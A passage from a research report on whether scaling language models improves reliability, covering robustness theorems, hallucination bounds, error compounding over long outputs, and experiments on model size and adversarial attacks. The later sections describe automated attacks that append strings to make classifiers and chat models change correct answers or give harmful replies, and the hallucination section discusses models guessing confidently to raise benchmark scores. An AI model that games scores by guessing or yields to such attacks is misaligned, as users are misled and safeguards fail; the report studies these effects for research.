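Later papers have tested how much of this depends on the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) obtains the same bound for a family of distributions with heavier tails, but needs an extra condition on the model's capacity. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on parameter size for a common type of two-layer network. The limit cannot be removed for all networks, because Bubeck and Sellke had already constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

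Dropping the isoperimetry assumption changes the answer more. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) allowed any distribution of inputs in a bounded space and obtained a lower bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. Under that bound, about $n$ parameters might be enough for a robust fit. They add that networks with 10 to 100 million parameters have fitted ImageNet robustly, whereas Bubeck and Sellke had suggested that this might need a thousand times as many. The two theorems are compatible, since the stronger bound still holds wherever the data satisfy isoperimetry. Nobody has established which bound describes photographs better, let alone text.

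Wu and colleagues also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size. As examples accumulate in a fixed space, they lie closer together, and a smooth function cannot fit noisy labels that differ between close neighbours. With ten billion examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 10 in ten dimensions but only 1.02 in a thousand, so this limit matters mainly for low-dimensional data.

All these bounds concern how smoothly a model fits its training data, whereas users care about new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between the two open, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on it. On new data, no model can have an average squared error below the noise level, with or without an attacker. But a smooth model that has memorised noise can have an error below that level on its training data, even under small attacks, so its robustness in training overstates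 its robustness in use. The number of parameters enters the paper's bounds only with further assumptions about the data, such as isoperimetry.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) extends the law to the cross-entropy loss used to pretrain language models, with the unpredictability of the next token taking the place of label noise. The theorem applies only if a model's training loss falls below the level set by that unpredictability. In the scaling laws, loss approaches this irreducible level from above, and a model that sees most of its text only once has little chance of getting below it by memorising.

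*The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves a related law for classifiers, including ones whose output changes abruptly, and notes that transformer attention in general has no finite Lipschitz constant. It also suggests that today's language models have enough capacity to bring their training loss close to zero, and that the theory may help explain why they still generalise. But a model's capacity to memorise its training data is not evidence that it does so in an ordinary training run.

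Even if the law did apply, the usual way of scaling would not reduce its lower bound. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing parameters and training text at the same rate. If we count each token as an example, the ratio $n/p$ stays constant, and so does the bound. To reduce the bound, a developer would have to increase parameters faster than data.

### Facts that appear only once

Another kind of theorem concerns knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper's explanation starts with the base model, before it is trained as an assistant.

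They first connect writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors. A base model can take the test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least about twice its error rate on this test:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

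The fraction compares the number of valid statements with the number of plausible errors. It is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures one form of miscalibration. It is normally small after pretraining, because if it were large, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

The result about rare facts assumes that the answers are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. Let $\mathrm{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. For $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

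$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - r_N, \qquad r_N = \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $r_N$ is a correction that shrinks as the training data grow. If the model is perfectly calibrated in this sense and the data contain 100 million examples of birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is 18%.

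Alan Turing devised a statistical method for estimating the chance of encountering something new from the share of observations that have occurred only once. If a birdwatcher's first hundred sightings include twenty species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a singleton rate of 20% suggests that about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays were not in the model's training data. Training texts usually give a date where a birthday is called for, so a calibrated base model also gives one, with roughly a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

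This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. The singleton rate is the same for a larger network trained on the same text. Adding text has a mixed effect because it repeats some facts that used to be rare and introduces new ones that appear only once.

The result assumes that answers are arbitrary, which limits where it applies. A larger model may be able to work out a rare fact from related ones, such as a person's native language from the town where they grew up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, contrasts one-off details with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not lead to unavoidable errors.

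Some errors come instead from a model too weak to represent the pattern, and a better model can remove them. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot distinguish whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the pronoun that settles it is at the start of the sentence. If both cases are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong however much text it is trained on. A transformer that processes the whole sentence does not have this limitation. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one. That improvement came with longer reasoning, so it is not evidence for scaling in the narrow sense.

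### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, could also teach it to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. A random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

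Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the other 30, while the second guesses and gets three of them right. The second model's accuracy is 73%, compared with 70% for the first, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will choose the second even though it gave 27 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which would match a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is right with probability $c$ can then expect

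$$c - 3(1-c) = 4c-3$$

points from answering. This is positive only when $c$ is above 0.75. At 80% confidence an answer is worth 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it costs 0.6. Under this rule the cautious model in the example still scores 70, but the guesser falls to $73 - 81 = -8$.

The bound on base models therefore does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, passes sums to a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is of little use for other questions. Such a system also has to deviate from the calibration that pretraining produces, and post-training can cause that deviation.

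OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the research, makes the same reply. It also lists as a common misconception the idea that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations. A small model that knows little can avoid them by declining to answer nearly every question, while a large model that knows much more may still guess when it doesn't know the answer. On this account, knowledge can grow with scale, but whether a model tends to guess depends on what post-training rewards. Measurements are needed to find out how often released models guess.

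### A ceiling set by missing context

Sometimes the problem is that the prompt does not contain enough information to settle the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for this case. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the desired output. The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain the output is before anyone reads the prompt, in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of those bits that the prompt supplies. The ceiling is the ratio

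$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model works only from the prompt, so its output cannot carry more information about $Y$ than the prompt does. This holds for any architecture and any number of parameters.

Majumdar divides the remaining gap, $1-R^*$, into a resolvable part and a subjective part. Additional context, such as a customer's records or a search result, can close the resolvable part. The subjective part depends on preferences that have no settled value, so nothing can close it. For example, if a shop assistant has to pick the one birthday card a customer has in mind from eight equally likely ones, $H(Y)$ is three bits.

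| What the model has to go on | Cards still possible | Share of uncertainty resolved | Best chance of picking the exact card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, "a card for my sister" | 4 | 1/3 | 25% |
| The request and a record of past purchases | 2 | 2/3 | 50% |

If the choice between the last two cards depends only on the customer's mood, the subjective gap is one third. A bigger model cannot beat the percentages in the table, but the purchase record doubles the chance of success.

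As the table also shows, accuracy can exceed the ceiling. Suppose an office approves 90% of applications at random. The content of an application then gives no information about the decision, so $R^*$ is zero, but a model that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time. Majumdar's statement that no model can exceed the ceiling is true only if reliability means the share of uncertainty resolved.

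The ceiling is also misleading when many different outputs are correct. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely programming requests, each with its own 1,024 equally likely correct programs. The exact text of the program has 20 bits of entropy, and the request supplies 10 of them, which gives a ceiling of one half. But a model that writes any of the correct programs for each request will pass every test. If $Y$ stands for what the program does instead of how it is written, the ceiling is 1. Majumdar acknowledges this and classifies code by whether it works.

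He also derives a bound that allows for several acceptable answers. If $F$ is the chance of an acceptable output, $N$ is the largest number of reference answers that a single output can match, and $B$ is the number of bits an output of that length could carry, then

$$1-F \ge \frac{H(Y)-\log_2(2N)}{B} - R^*$$

In the programming example, the smallest $B$ that can hold all the programs is 20 bits. With that value, if only the exact reference text counts, $N$ is 1 and the model must fail at least $19/20 - 1/2 = 45\%$ of the time. If any of the 1,024 correct programs counts, the right-hand side is $9/20 - 1/2$, which is negative, so the bound rules nothing out. A real program of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,536 could carry 1,600 bits. With $B$ at 1,600 and the same 20 bits of entropy, the bound is negative even if only the exact text counts. The bound is informative only when the output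 is highly unpredictable, the prompt reveals little and few answers are acceptable.

Factual questions fit the definition awkwardly. A person's birthday is fixed, so a question that gives her full name and asks when she was born determines the answer, and the ceiling should be 1. Majumdar nevertheless places factual questions among the tasks with missing context, because a search can help. In such cases the model lacks a fact it failed to learn, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues analyse.

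Majumdar links the ceiling to the scaling laws through the irreducible loss, which he identifies with $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty that remains once the model has the prompt. Scaling cannot lower this floor, but retrieval and clearer instructions can, as far as the resolvable part goes. (He also argues that producing an answer token by token can reduce reliability further as outputs get longer.)

As evidence, Majumdar looked at benchmarks on which the five best models have nearly the same score, a sign that progress has stalled. Among these, the mathematics benchmarks had stalled close to a perfect score, but most of the writing benchmarks had stalled well below it, as had Natural Questions and QuAC, two sets of relatively ambiguous questions. The theory predicts this pattern, but mistakes in an answer key, or graders who cannot distinguish good writing from better writing, would also produce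 it.

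## Whether errors compound over long outputs

A model that writes one token at a time continues from whatever it has already written, mistakes included. In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that this dooms autoregressive language models. His post, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, starts from the probability $e$ that a new token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk and nothing later repairs an error, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

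$$P = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun argued that if each token has the same independent probability $e$ of making an answer wrong, the probability that the whole answer is correct falls exponentially towards zero as the answer gets longer. He accepted that training can reduce $e$, but held that only a model that is not autoregressive could remove the problem.

The same formula can support a much more hopeful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with a success rate $s$, given an accuracy of $p$ per step:

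$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 90% | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 105 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 1,054 | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the tasks a model can sustain ten times as long. A test of single steps can therefore make progress appear to be slowing when it isn't. As accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%, the gains shrink, but each one doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time.

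If the formula holds, a larger model stays correct for longer only because it makes fewer errors at each step. That would be a capability gain, which the capability forecast would already include. Scale would add robustness in the stricter sense only if a larger model's accuracy per step also declined less as the output grew.

### Equal, independent and unrepaired errors

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists the assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth.

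Unequal error rates alone can change the result greatly. Suppose a model errs on 0.1% of tokens in half of its tasks and on 1.9% in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 0.7% of its 500-token answers will be correct. In fact, 30% would be correct, nearly all of them on the easier tasks.

The best evidence on error repair comes from agents carrying out tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Every step in the software and terminal runs was labelled correct or incorrect.

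| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Errors in these runs tended to cluster, but agents sometimes recovered from them. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery between software and terminal tasks to feedback. A software agent can learn from a failing test that it made a mistake it hadn't noticed, and from a passing test that its repair worked, while a terminal often gives no such confirmation. The clustering is harder to interpret, because hard tasks produce many wrong steps, and these would follow one another to some extent even if no error caused the next.

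Miranda proposes replacing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance at each step of getting back on track. With the software-engineering figures above, the share of wrong steps in such a model would level off at about 5%, no matter how long the run. Miranda suggests testing this on systems with a strict checker, such as software that verifies mathematical proofs. In Majumdar's theory, a perfect checker also limits the accumulated error by inspecting and correcting the output at intervals.

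Agents do sometimes recover without such a checker. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later ones. The rate was 76% for later errors of the same type as the first and 48% for others. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that a model reviewing its own reasoning without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve it, and can make it worse. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which self-correction is especially bad at fixing. If this is right, scaling lowers the error rate but makes the remaining errors harder to fix.

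### Key tokens

Some tokens matter much more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, distinguish key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from tokens that grammar and the nearby words largely determine. A factual claim or a choice between "therefore" and "however" would contain key tokens. If $k$ of an answer's $n$ tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

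$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended appreciably on distant context. If these key tokens always make up 9% of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, as LeCun argued, but about eleven times more slowly. For the decline to be slower than exponential, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, because even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of decisions.

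The table compares four growth patterns. Each assumes that 90 of the first 1,000 tokens are key tokens, that key tokens have a 1% error rate, and that the rest have no errors, so the chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens is always 40%.

| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
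| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| None after the first 1,000 | 90 | 40% |

The lower rows also hold only if the error rate on ordinary tokens falls towards zero as the text grows. If it stayed at one in 10,000, errors on these tokens would reduce each figure in the last column to between 37% and 40% of its value.

Arbuzov and colleagues present the model as a synthesis of other people's findings. Nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates on a single benchmark, so their predicted curves are not fits to data. Part of their explanation relies on recent studies of how models represent words internally, which they say would be more convincing if replicated on larger models. They also cannot predict whether a model's mistakes will vary between attempts, and voting among several answers helps only when they do. The hypothesis is most plausible for essays and conversation. It is less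 plausible for long calculations, because nearly every step is a key step, and most of the controlled experiments use tasks of that kind.

### Execution without planning or recall

When a model fails at a long task, it may have chosen a bad plan, lacked some knowledge or carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues isolated the last of these, execution, by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, a model given those two words first, in that order, should report 88 and then 57.

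The runs were scored in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model correctly updated its previous total, right or wrong, so an earlier error does not by itself lower the score on later turns.

The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and three of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Each model did 100 runs and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn declined as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate.

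Larger models lasted longer in both families, and the gains showed no sign of diminishing. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. They stress that the larger models lasted longer even though most of the smaller ones were already nearly perfect on a single turn. That doesn't quite establish a gain beyond capability. In 100 runs, a model with 99% accuracy makes about one error on the first turn, and a model with 99.9% accuracy will probably make none. Their first-turn results look almost identical, but by the formula the more accurate model lasts ten times as long.

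The models had difficulty keeping track of the total. When they only had to look up numbers, or only add two given numbers, they stayed nearly perfect over many turns. When they had to add given numbers to a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same range of Qwen3 sizes and found that a written counter, which the model raises by one at each step, stays accurate where the running sum fails.

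### Errors that lead to more errors

Turn accuracy might decline because the transcript gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from length itself. This decline was smaller in larger models. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history.

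Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further in every non-reasoning model, including those three. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, and a transcript full of errors is most likely to continue with more errors. They report that the effect grew with model size. A larger model still has an advantage in practice because it starts making mistakes later and so has fewer of them in its transcript.

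Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks instead of continuing a text plausibly. Another is that the set-up deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn afresh. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

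Other remedies worked less well:

- Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps, without special training to reason, still self-conditioned.
- Instructions to recheck the running total helped Gemma 3 at first but filled its context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the recheck itself.
- Showing the model only the most recent turns helped considerably, but this is possible only when the latest total contains everything the next step needs.

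The benefit of reasoning came from inference compute and a different kind of training, so it is not a gain from scaling as this report defines it.

A separate experiment supports the finding that earlier errors cause later ones. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) asked models to write the complement of a DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G. They then altered letters the models had already written and had the models generate a later letter again. Corrupting correct letters reduced accuracy more than fixing wrong ones improved it. The accuracy of everything written so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters. Accuracy also fell with length itself, but 95% of that decline had occurred by about the 67th letter.

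Amit and colleagues also report that, across their tasks, once 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. That figure is less reliable than the experiment because they score each item by its position. If a model leaves out one letter, every later letter shifts one place and most count as wrong.

Plain copying may be part of the reason errors compound in agents. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models that had just made a failed request to a software tool. With the failed request and its error message in the transcript, the models' preferred next action was the identical request in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the request in the transcript, and the content of the error message made little difference.

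Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% on a simulated shop and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates because someone had to decide from a written description whether an agent was repeating its earlier mistakes.

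### Success rates that fall faster than exponentially

If each error makes the next more likely, or if length does harm of its own, success should fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found such a decline in repetitive tasks. They asked five leading models of 2025 to replace each letter of a string with the next in the alphabet, to add long numbers, or to multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. An answer counted only if all of it was right. They described the results with

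$$P(N) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the length of the problem and $\beta_0$ is a basic error rate. If $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10, and ordinary exponential decay fitted worse on all 19 combinations of model and task. To see the difference, take a model whose success falls to 50% at 100 letters. Under exponential decay it would succeed 71% of the time at 50 letters and 25% at 200. With $\alpha$ at 1.01, a typical value for such a length, the figures are about 81% and 2%.

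A mixture of easy and hard cases cannot explain this, because it makes the success rate fall more slowly than exponentially. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, and a different formula fitted better in 14 of the 19 cases. But the estimated length at which the success rate falls to 50% changed by at most 15% between formulas.

| Model | Letters replaced (13-letter alphabet) | Digits in each number added |
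|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | – |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

Grok 4 lasted longer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on letters but did much worse on sums, so the length a model can sustain depends on the task.

These curves do not show why the decline speeds up, and Hou and colleagues do not settle the question. Each point comes from problems of a different length, and a longer string may make every letter harder to get right, including the first. The models also answered ten problems in each reply, so their outputs were about ten times the lengths in the table.

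*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models get worse over long outputs even when they have no earlier errors to copy. It divided the correct output of a long procedure, such as tracing a route through a list of connected cities, into four parts. Before scoring each part, it gave the model the correct text of all the parts before it. Models still did worse on the later parts, so length or distance from the instructions must have contributed. This doesn't contradict the near-perfect results of the largest models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, which covered only 100 short turns, while the longest tasks in *LongProc* required up to 8,000 tokens.

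Their results also include two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. From tasks of about 500 tokens to tasks of about 8,000, the average score fell from 29.7 to 5.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.9 to 24.2 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model kept a third of its score, while the smaller kept less than a fifth. If we treat the scores as success rates, though, the odds of success fell to roughly an eighth of their initial value for both models. The larger model was better at every length but, by that measure, no more robust to length. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of tasks differed slightly.

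### Newer models

The absolute lengths in these experiments go out of date quickly. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, handled at most six. Among models that reasoned first, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's to about one in 540. The products differ in training and reasoning as well as size, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of size.

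A program generates these problems, so evaluators can test each new model on problems whose answers it hasn't seen. A high score on the single-reply test may not show that a model can carry out steps in order, because a network could in theory learn to add a whole list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again found that models needed written reasoning to make any progress.

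Experiments that edit the transcript can show whether a particular new model self-conditions, but the result may not hold for its successor. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the models Sinha and colleagues studied, and two older models on spatial puzzles. Each model attempted each puzzle 50 times with and without two earlier wrong answers in the transcript. The correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model ignored the wrong answers, its correlation would be close to 1, apart from chance variation. Earlier mistakes therefore seem to influence which puzzles all three models solve, including the newest, although the correlation does not measure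 how much accuracy the models lose.

Hou and colleagues switched off code execution, so their results apply to models without tools. An agent that can run code could add two 300-digit numbers with a one-line program. It would still have to copy the numbers correctly, but it would not have to handle each carry itself.

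## Experiments that vary model size or thinking time

A new release rarely differs from its predecessor only in size, so researchers come closest to isolating the effect of size by comparing models within a family, which one developer has trained in nearly the same way at several sizes. The best-controlled example is Pythia, a family of ten open language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens. If a large Pythia model withstands an attack that a small one doesn't, the difference can't be due to better training data.

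Even this comparison varies more than parameter count, because larger networks use more compute for every token, so the larger Pythia models also had more training compute. The amount of text is fixed across the family, so the comparison shows the effect of adding parameters, which is only part of what developers do when they scale. The Chinchilla recipe, for example, increases text and parameters together. Newer families are more capable but less uniform. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went through several further stages of training after pretraining, and Alibaba has not released the training data.

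### What vision research found about data

Research on image classifiers shows why it matters to hold the training data constant. Training on random fractions of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy on a shifted test beyond what accuracy on the standard test predicts. OpenAI later trained its CLIP models on 400 million captioned images from the web. They lost only six points on the newly collected photographs of ImageNetV2, while a typical ImageNet classifier lost about 12.

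In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested which of CLIP's differences from earlier classifiers made it more robust. They recovered the original text that photographers had posted with 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both stayed close to the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so learning from language had not made the first model more robust. The earlier experiments with random fractions had ruled out the number of images as the explanation, and CLIP's developers had already found that network size made no difference to its robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the main cause was CLIP's more varied mix of training images.

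Shi and colleagues later found that much of the advantage depends on using ImageNet as the ordinary test, so it may be smaller than it first appeared. Even so, any robustness gained by training a language model on more text may come from the variety of the text rather than the amount.

### Size without safety training

Howe and colleagues ran the most extensive experiment on model size and attacks. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to classify text, using 20,000 examples per task. Then they ran automated attacks that add a short string to the input to make the model change a correct answer. The Pythia results varied greatly between tasks.

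| Task | What the model decides | Attack success as Pythia models grow |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | Falls from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest |
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| WordLength | Whether the first word is longer than the second | No clear change |

Differences in ordinary accuracy do not explain this pattern. Between the smallest and largest Pythia models, accuracy rose from 86% to about 96% on film reviews and from 88% to 96% on word lengths. The gains were similar, but only the film-review classifier became harder to attack.

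Size mattered less in Qwen2.5. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on a task about harmful replies, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the narrower range of sizes they tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set contributed, because larger models had generated much of the text. If so, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model had already benefited from larger models, and comparing sizes within the family underestimates the effect of size alone.

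Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust on only one task, refusing harmful requests. For that task, the researchers used the chat versions, which had already had safety training. They think this training explains the result, because larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

The attack success rate also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. It rose smoothly with the attacker's compute at every model size. Larger Pythia models took more rounds of attack to defeat, while Qwen2.5 models of all sizes took a similar number. Larger models always took more compute to attack, but this was partly because each query to them uses more.

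### Adversarial training in small and large models

Few companies release a model without safety training, so whether size makes that training work better is the more practical question. Howe and colleagues tested this with repeated rounds of adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful and unsuccessful attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples.

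Adversarial training quickly reduced attack success at every model size. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Performance on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Without adversarial training, adding parameters had sometimes not improved robustness at all.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, so they were more sample-efficient, but they were less compute-efficient because each round takes more compute in a bigger network. For example, a model with ten times as many parameters as another that needs half as many rounds will need fewer examples of attacks, but its adversarial training will still take about five times as much compute. A developer would therefore prefer the larger model if short of examples and the smaller one if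 short of compute.

Large models that started with an advantage kept it during training but did not increase it. Size helped most clearly when the attack changed slightly. After training against attack strings at the end of an email, the larger spam classifiers kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller ones improved more slowly against this version or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

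### Attack and defence budgets

An attacker can also buy more compute, so Howe and colleagues compared the two budgets. For each Pythia size, they calculated how much compute an attacker needs to defeat a spam classifier 2% of the time, given how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relationship is close to a straight line, and its slope $s$ has a simple meaning:

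$$\text{doubling the defender's compute multiplies the attacker's cost by } 2^s$$

If the slope $s$ is 1, the attacker's budget must grow in proportion to the defender's. If it is 0.5, for example, a defender who doubles their budget forces the attacker to increase theirs by only 41%. All the measured slopes were below 1, so at any fixed model size the attacker gains when both sides double their budgets. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

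Moving to a larger model shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that, if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is the study's most optimistic result for someone who expects scale to bring security, but it is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. It also depends on the defence, since more efficient forms of adversarial training exist and could change the slopes. The benefit also requires developers to keep using adversarial training as their models grow.

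### Misspellings, negation and unusual tokens

Most users who send a model odd inputs are misspelling words, writing informally or adding a "not" that changes the problem, rather than attacking the model. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) made small changes of this kind to existing test questions and measured the percentage of questions on which a model's answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A lower percentage is better. The study tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems.

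| Change to the problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Active verb made passive | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 13 changes | 10.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

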